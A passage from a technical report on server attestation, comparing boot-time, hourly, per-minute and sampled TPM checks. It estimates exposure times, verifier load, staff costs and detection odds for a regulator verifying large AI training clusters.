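- R is the time the revocation takes to reach every other machine.
- C is the longest time that an open connection can continue after the revocation arrives. It is zero if the revocation closes connections.

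If the operator doesn't revoke credentials and only refuses to renew them, the formula becomes

E = I + L + C

where L is the time left on the machine's credential when the failed check begins. Verification doesn't add to the total, because the credential is running out in the meantime. This assumes that the issuer doesn't renew the credential before the result arrives.

Suppose an operator checks its servers every hour. Verification takes five seconds, a revocation takes 10 minutes to reach the whole fleet, and connections can stay open for 30 minutes. The exposure time is

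60 min + 5 s + 10 min + 30 min ≈ 1 hour 40 minutes

Checking every minute would reduce this to about 41 minutes, and checking more often could not bring it below 40. At that point the operator would gain more by closing connections on revocation, which would reduce it to about 11 minutes.

Now suppose the operator has no revocation system and issues credentials that last two days, about as long as the workload certificates that Google described in 2022. A server might renew its credential just before it fails an hourly check, so L can be almost 48 hours:

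1 h + 48 h + 0.5 h = 49.5 hours

If the operator instead dropped the hourly checks and required fresh evidence at each renewal, the interval would be 48 hours and the failed server would have no time left on its credential. The exposure time would be 48 + 0 + 0.5 = 48.5 hours. The hourly checks would alert staff much earlier, but they wouldn't remove the server any sooner unless someone acted on the alert.

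Both formulas apply only to changes that the check can detect. If a server is checked only at boot, I is the time until the next restart, which could be 90 days if it is running a long job. For an exploit that changes only memory, I has no upper limit, because the next check will pass too. For a newly discovered vulnerability, the time is counted from when the operator withdraws approval from the old software, and the server may have been open to attack for months before that.

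### Arguments for checking at boot

A boot check depends on few other services, which is why Google seals credentials and stores policies locally. A verifier that checks servers every few seconds must always be available, as must its network connections. It also gives attackers a new target. Keylime's threat model counts causing a healthy server to fail as a successful attack, because such failures could spread through a network.

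An operator can reduce this risk by giving a server that stops replying more time than one that returns a bad measurement, but an attacker who blocks the replies also gets the extra time.

Reference values are also easier to get right for a boot than for a running system. A server loads a limited set of components at start-up, but after running for a month it may have used thousands of files, some of which changed in updates.

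This advantage is smaller on mixed hardware because, as NVIDIA notes, different platforms can produce different register values even when everything else is the same. A fixed, read-only image also makes the files on a running server more predictable. The difficulty therefore depends more on how strictly the operator controls its software than on when it checks.

The strongest practical argument for checking at boot is that restarting a server can also fix it. Google's procedure for a vulnerable kernel amounts to a forced reboot, since a server can't rejoin the cluster until it restarts with the patched version. The restart also clears malicious code that exists only in memory, which repeated quotes would neither find nor remove.

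Forcing a reboot to remove an attacker erases evidence that investigators might want and interrupts whatever the server is doing. If the attacker used a flaw that nobody has patched, the same packet will work again after the restart.

### Arguments for repeating the check

Repeated boot quotes would show only that the TPM stayed reachable and whether it restarted. They would miss changes that an owner or tenant made while the machine was running, though the usual argument for repeated checks is that a lot can change in 90 days of uptime. An operator concerned about new programs needs runtime measurements and has to maintain a list of approved files.

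Newly discovered vulnerabilities are a better reason to repeat a boot quote. Once the operator changes the policy to reject the old kernel, every server that booted it fails its next check without having to restart first. The operator could instead use its inventory to revoke those servers' credentials directly, but it could miss servers where an update failed, because the inventory records what each server should be running. The quote shows what each server actually loaded, which is even more useful to an outside party that can't rely on the operator's inventory.

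### Checks after events, and scheduled reboots

An operator can get much of this benefit without frequent scheduled checks by checking servers when relevant events occur. Google checks before assigning a job, and NVIDIA's software checks when a tenant leaves. A policy change could also trigger a check. If an operator withdrew old software once a month, checking after every change would take 12 checks per server a year, compared with 8,760 if the checks were hourly. A lost network connection could be another trigger, since a server drops off the network when it restarts.

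The server can also report events itself. *Attestation Event Stream Subscription* (Birkholz, Voit and Pan, 2026) proposes a way for a verifier to subscribe to evidence from a network device with a TPM. When software on the device extends a register, the device sends a notification and new evidence, so the verifier doesn't have to wait for the next scheduled check. A server with IMA might report thousands of register changes within a few hours, so an operator would probably want to group them.

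In such a system, silence may mean that nothing has changed or that an attacker is blocking the messages. An operator can tell the two apart by adding a slow timer, such as one required report an hour. For events that the server reports, I falls to a few seconds, while for events that someone suppresses it is an hour. An exploit that changes only memory still doesn't trigger a report, because it doesn't extend a register.

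Scheduled reboots limit exploits that exist only in memory. If every server restarts once a week, the malicious code lasts at most seven days, and three and a half days on average if attacks are equally likely at any moment. This works even if the operator never detects the attack, and resetCount provides evidence that the restarts took place.

The loss of capacity can be small if the restarts are spread out. If each server in a fleet of 10,000 restarted once a week and took 10 minutes, about 60 would restart every hour and about 10 would be unavailable at any time, or 0.1% of the fleet. This estimate fits services that can move work from one server to another. A training run that needs all its servers at once would have to pause each time a group of them restarted.

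A reboot also doesn't invalidate a credential that an attacker has copied to another computer. To end that access, the operator has to issue a new credential after the restart and revoke the old one. Keeping the private key in a chip that never releases it prevents the key from being copied in the first place.

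## What each checking frequency would cost a regulator of AI training

An operator attests its servers to keep intruders and faulty software out of its own fleet. A government agency or treaty body that supervised AI training would worry mainly that the operator itself was breaking the rules. The regulator would want to know which machines are in use, whether they run approved software, and whether a training run stays within the limits its developer declared, such as a cap on total computation.

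### What a boot quote can tell a regulator

| What the regulator wants to know | What a valid boot quote shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which machines are in use | A registered server has power and can be reached | Servers that nobody registered |
| Whether they run approved software | The firmware and operating system loaded at the last start | Programs started since then, and changes in memory |
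| Whether a run stays within its limits | Nothing | How much computation the run has used, and on what data |

The last row shows the most serious gap. Suppose a developer has 100,000 accelerators, the chips that do the calculations for AI, in 12,500 servers. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports about 450 trillion operations a second per GPU in a test at Meta with 98,000 GPUs. At that speed, the developer's cluster would perform about 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations a day. The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on general-purpose models whose training used more than 10²⁵ operations (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The cluster would pass that threshold in less than three days, but the boot registers would hold the same values on day 4 as on day 2, because the same kernel can run a short training job or a long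 one.

Other methods would have to measure the run itself. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters that record operations, but Ansari considers them weak against a determined operator because firmware can access them. Boot attestation could help by confirming that approved firmware was reporting the count. Ansari expects attestation based on existing commercial hardware to be ready in the near term, but a version that could withstand a state with physical access to the chips still needs research.

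A regulator could also account for all computing capacity, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes, so that none is left for a prohibited run. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies similar reasoning to a single data center. If nearly all its significant workloads come with verified reports of the computation, data and model size, the regulator can infer that no significant unreported run took place there.

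That inference applies only inside the data center. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, treat monitored chips, newly made chips and hidden chips as separate problems, and conclude that finding hidden chips is the first to become unmanageable as the amount needed for a violation shrinks. Satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. As *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out, a developer could do forbidden research in a small secret cluster and then use the results in a large declared one. Even checking the declared servers every minute would not reveal the secret cluster.

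### What the law requires now

Ansari's April 2026 review found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on figures that developers reported, and that none had an independent technical check. The US reporting rules came from an executive order that the government revoked in January 2025. In the UK, developers submit models for testing voluntarily.

The nearest US proposal, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips, through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. In mid-November 2026 it was still a bill, one of three on chip security that might become part of the Senate's annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The March 2026 version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), covers chips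 that companies export or transfer abroad and would give the government up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Even if Congress passes the bill, a regulator would not learn from it what a server booted or how much computation a training run used.

### The computing load

The rest of this example uses the hypothetical cluster of 12,500 servers with eight accelerators each. The label (A) marks every other assumed number, and any result calculated from one is equally uncertain.

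| When the regulator checks | Checks a day | Checks a second |
|---|---|---|
| At boot, with one restart per server a month (A) | 417 | 0.005 |
| Every hour | 300,000 | 3.5 |
| Every minute | 18 million | 208 |

The 2016 Keylime tests suggest that even the last row is a modest load. Schear and colleagues needed 4.64 ms to check a quote, so 208 checks a second would take 0.97 seconds of processing, which would occupy about one processor core. They also tried a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer, and concluded that an inexpensive device could check hundreds of virtual machines every 5 to 10 seconds. Checking 200 machines every 10 seconds is 20 checks a second, almost six times the load from hourly checks in the example.

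A regulator would need to plan more for the time spent waiting for TPMs than for the verifier's calculations. With a network round trip of 100 ms, each of the test verifier's 50 processes took about 0.24 seconds per quote. A hardware TPM would add 0.725 seconds to each quote. To complete 208 checks a second, the verifier would therefore need about 200 processes, each waiting for a different server. The researchers ran up to about 300 processes on one machine.

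The checks would put little load on the servers. Making one quote a minute would occupy a TPM about 1.2% of the time, and the TPM takes no part in training. Quotes from the whole cluster would use about 0.7 megabits per second of network capacity.

The load grows with the number of roots of trust in each server. Suppose each server has 12 (A): one for the main processor, one for the management controller, two for network cards and eight for the accelerators. Checking all of them every minute would take 2,500 checks a second, the highest rate Keylime reached on one machine. Accelerators and network cards use other protocols, so that rate is only a rough guide. But even if the regulator needed ten verifier machines (A), they would add less than 0.1% to the number of servers. The computing load is therefore a poor reason to choose hourly checks over checks every minute.

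### How often servers restart during training

The monthly restart matters more because a regulator that checks only at boot depends on it. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of them. At that rate, the example cluster would have about 29 interruptions a day. For 100,000 GPUs, the researchers estimate one failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. *MCCL* (2026) cites a similar estimate that a cluster of that size would have its first failure within half an hour even if each network link failed only once in five years.

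Although these interruptions are frequent for the job, they rarely affect any one server. If every interruption restarted one server, chosen at random, a given server would restart about once every 5 months at the higher rate and once every 14 months at the lower one. Over a 90-day run, between 19% and 44% of the servers would restart at least once. The monthly figure therefore depends on planned maintenance. An operator could postpone that maintenance until after the run, and most servers would then finish the run without a new boot check.

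Restarting a training job doesn't necessarily restart its servers. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a job on 1,000 GPUs that ran in 28 separate stretches over 10 days. Engineers stopped it sometimes because of faults and sometimes to change the training code. After such a stop, a server can load the new program while its kernel keeps running, and its boot registers stay the same.

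A regulator could still check servers during these stops. At 80 restarts a day, checking every server each time would take a million checks a day. Recovery takes up to 10 minutes at this scale, according to Salpekar and colleagues, so the verifier would need to complete only about 21 checks a second while the accelerators were idle anyway. The regulator would get fresh quotes every 18 minutes on average without interrupting the training. It would also need a timer to trigger checks, since an operator might go longer without a restart.

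### Keeping the reference values current

Whenever the operator changes the firmware or the operating system, the regulator needs new reference hashes. It could accept the operator's hashes, but the check would then show only that the servers match the operator's declaration. An operator could declare a kernel that hides part of a training run, and every server would pass. To rule that out, the regulator would have to examine the software and confirm that the hashes come from that code.

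Suppose the operator makes four changes a month (A), and each takes a specialist 16 hours to review and enter (A). That is 64 hours a month, whether the servers report once a month or once a minute.

The work would grow quickly if the regulator also wanted to approve the files that a server uses after boot, because ordinary updates would then cause false alarms, as they do with Keylime. Accepting signed files helps, but *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) explains that an update can also contain scripts that change the system's configuration. The paper's remedy is an intermediate store that rewrites updates so that the verifier can check the resulting changes.

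Training code changes even more often than system software. Over three months, ByteDance recorded 9,582 manual restarts to adjust code or data, 17.3% of all incidents in its training jobs. A regulator that had to approve each new version of a training program could hold up the work several times a week. Limiting the policy to the boot software avoids these delays, but the regulator then can't tell which training program is running.

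### Why faulty updates cause more alarms than frequent checks do

A server raises an alarm if the reference value for its new software is wrong. It fails every later check too, but staff have only one fault to fix. The number of servers that fail for this reason in a month is

changes × share of changes with an error × servers updated before the rollout stops

If the operator makes four changes a month, one in 10 changes contains an error (A), and 200 servers are updated before staff notice (A), then 4 × 0.1 × 200 = 80 servers would fail each month. With eight changes a month, 160 would fail. The formula doesn't include the number of checks, so if the regulator doubled them, the total would stay at 80, or fall slightly because staff might stop the rollout sooner. These alarms could be the main burden, since rollout bugs cause most attestation failures at Google.

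Temporary faults, such as lost replies and overloaded servers, cause more failures when checks are more frequent. The table assumes one such fault per 100,000 checks (A) and no retries.

| | At boot | 300 random servers a day | Every hour | Every minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks a month | 12,500 | 9,000 | 9 million | 540 million |
| Servers that fail after faulty changes | 80 | 80, of which the sample finds about 2 | 80 | 80 |
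| Alarms from passing faults | 0.1 | 0.1 | 90 | 5,400 |

If staff spent 15 minutes on each of the 5,400 alarms (A), they would need 1,350 hours a month, the work of about eight people. Repeating a failed check before raising an alarm would remove most of the alarms.

A wrong policy can do more damage when checks are frequent. Suppose the regulator withdraws approval from the old kernel a week too early. With checks at boot, only the 417 or so servers that restart that day are affected, but with checks every minute, all 12,500 fail almost at once. If each failure automatically removed a server, the whole cluster would stop, and the idle chips would cost $200,000 an hour at $2 per accelerator-hour (A). A regulator could guard against this by suspending automatic removals once more than a set number of servers had failed.

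### Uber's experience with frequent polling

Uber has dealt with temporary faults on a much larger fleet. It runs SPIRE, the software LinkedIn uses to issue identities to programs, on more than 250,000 machines. Every 10 seconds, a management program on each machine requests an identity from the local SPIRE agent to check that the agent is working, which adds up to about 25,000 checks a second across the fleet. These are health checks, not attestation, because a successful reply contains no evidence of what the machine booted.

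Uber first counted successes, failures and errors, but this led to false alarms, often because a machine was briefly overloaded or was entering or leaving service. Engineers then gave each machine a gauge that rises with every failure, up to a maximum, and falls with every success. A machine counts as unhealthy when its gauge passes a threshold about halfway to the maximum.

Suppose the maximum is 10 and the threshold is 5 (A). An overloaded machine that fails three checks reaches 3 and soon returns to zero, while a machine with a broken agent reaches 5 in less than a minute. Uber first ran the new rule in a preview mode, without acting on the results. It then allowed automatic reboots, but only for machines that held no lasting data.

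A regulator could treat missing replies in the same way, but there would be little reason to smooth wrong measurements. A bad boot register stays wrong until the server restarts, so one properly signed quote is enough to prove the mismatch. Smoothing would also let a dishonest operator's server ignore every second request without causing an alarm, because its gauge would stay at 0 or 1. The regulator would therefore need a separate limit on total missed replies.

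### Connections into the site

The verifier needs a secure network path to every server, and distance slows its checks. With a round trip of 150 ms, Keylime's 50-process verifier completed 141 checks a second, too few to check every server each minute. Schear and colleagues recommend placing the verifier beside the servers, which they found fastest and cheapest.

For a regulator, this would put the verifier in a building owned by the party under suspicion. The regulator would need a tamper-evident enclosure and occasional visits to inspect it, but the verifier would need only one narrow outside connection, for sending results and receiving new policies. Staff would also have to register each server's TPM key in person or rely on the operator's list, which might omit servers. No published figures show what such an installation would cost, but the cost would depend mainly on the number of sites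 and visits rather than the number of checks.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes placing a device at the link between the data center and the outside world to record traffic for later verification, with no connections to individual servers. This requires far less access, and the regulator doesn't have to trust the servers' own security chips. But the device would provide evidence of what the cluster sends and receives, not of what each server booted.

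### Interrupting a training run

Most large training runs are synchronous, meaning all the accelerators must finish each step before any can begin the next. If one server leaves, the whole run stops, loads its last saved state and resumes from there.

With a recovery time of 10 minutes, withdrawing one server from the example cluster would waste about 16,700 accelerator-hours. At $2 an hour (A), that is about $33,000, even if the alarm was false. Salpekar and colleagues developed a method that divides the cluster into 12 groups and lets 11 continue while the other recovers. This reduced the time that the whole cluster was stopped to about three minutes. With this method, the same withdrawal would waste about 6,000 accelerator-hours, or $12,000.

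Recovery can take longer on smaller clusters with less automation. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a training run on 504 GPUs in which only a third of automatic recovery attempts succeeded, counting each chain of retries as one attempt. The median downtime was 1.9 hours.

Operators could avoid most of these extra stops by waiting for the next hardware failure and withdrawing the server then. ByteDance already does something similar with code changes, which it saves for the next unavoidable stop. If failures occur at random and 18 minutes apart on average, the extra wait also averages 18 minutes. If servers had to be withdrawn within an hour (A), about 4% of withdrawals would need a separate stop.

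The operator also needs a replacement. ByteDance keeps spare machines running and tests them before they join a job, so an attestation check could be added to that test without further delay. But a faulty update that disqualified 200 servers might use up all the spares. If those servers were spread across all 12 of Meta's groups, no group could continue. An operator could limit the damage by updating one group at a time.

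A regulator investigating a training run of several months could often respond to a failed check by recording it, demanding an explanation and sending an inspector. It might not need to withdraw servers, whereas a security team wants to cut off an intruder within minutes.

### Checking a random sample

If the regulator only needs to find out whether the operator is cheating, it can check some of the servers. Suppose 1% of them, or 125, run unapproved software (A), and the regulator checks 300 at random. The chance of finding at least one is about

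1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

This treats each check as independent. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) gives the exact formula for a sample that never includes the same item twice. For m checks on n servers, of which k are bad, the chance is

1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. With 12,500 servers, the result is 95.3%. The size of the cluster hardly matters, so 300 checks would also be enough for a cluster ten times as large if 1% of its servers were bad.

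Sampling is much weaker against a few bad servers:

| Bad servers among 12,500 | Chance that one day's sample finds any | Chance over 30 daily samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 52% |
| 10 | 22% | More than 99.9% |
| 125 | 95% | More than 99.9% |

This weakness matters less for training than for ordinary security, because a large training run needs many servers, while an intruder may need only one. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes inspecting AI chips for traces of forbidden training, and larger runs require fewer inspections because they use more chips. If a developer used 10% of the example cluster, 29 checks would give a 95% chance of catching it, provided that the servers involved had booted unapproved software.

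The calculation depends on several conditions:

- The operator can't predict or influence the choice. Rehman makes this point about the periodic audits in the Chip Security Act, since a company that knows the date can move incriminating items beforehand.
- The list includes every server.
- The quote comes from the chosen server and not from a healthy one that answers on its behalf.
- The server is still in the wrong state when the request arrives. An operator could restart it with approved software first, but the TPM's restart counter would then rise.
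- The check always recognizes the deviation. If the forbidden training program runs on an approved kernel, the chance of finding it is zero however many servers the regulator samples.

### The four regimes compared

The exposure times below are the interval between checks plus one hour to withdraw the server (A), excluding the few seconds of verification. Staff time includes the 64 hours for reference values and eight hours for faulty rollouts, at an assumed 20 hours per rollout (A), but excludes site visits. The lower staff figures apply if repeated attempts filter out all temporary faults.

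| Regime | Load | Exposure time | Staff hours a month | What remains unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At boot, with one restart a month (A) | 417 checks a day | 30 days and 1 hour, or the whole run if the server never restarts | 72 | Servers still running withdrawn software, programs started after boot, changes in memory, the size of the run, undeclared servers |
| Daily sample of 300 (A) | 300 checks a day | No limit for a single server; about 1 day for the first detection, with 95% probability, if 1% deviate (A) | 72 | Most deviations limited to a few servers on any one day, programs started after boot, changes in memory, the size of the run, undeclared servers |
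| Every hour | 300,000 checks a day, or 3.5 a second | 2 hours | 72, or 95 without filtering | Programs started after boot, changes in memory, the size of the run, undeclared servers |
| Every minute | 18 million checks a day, or 208 a second | 1 hour 1 minute | 72, or 1,422 without filtering | Programs started after boot, changes in memory, the size of the run, undeclared servers |
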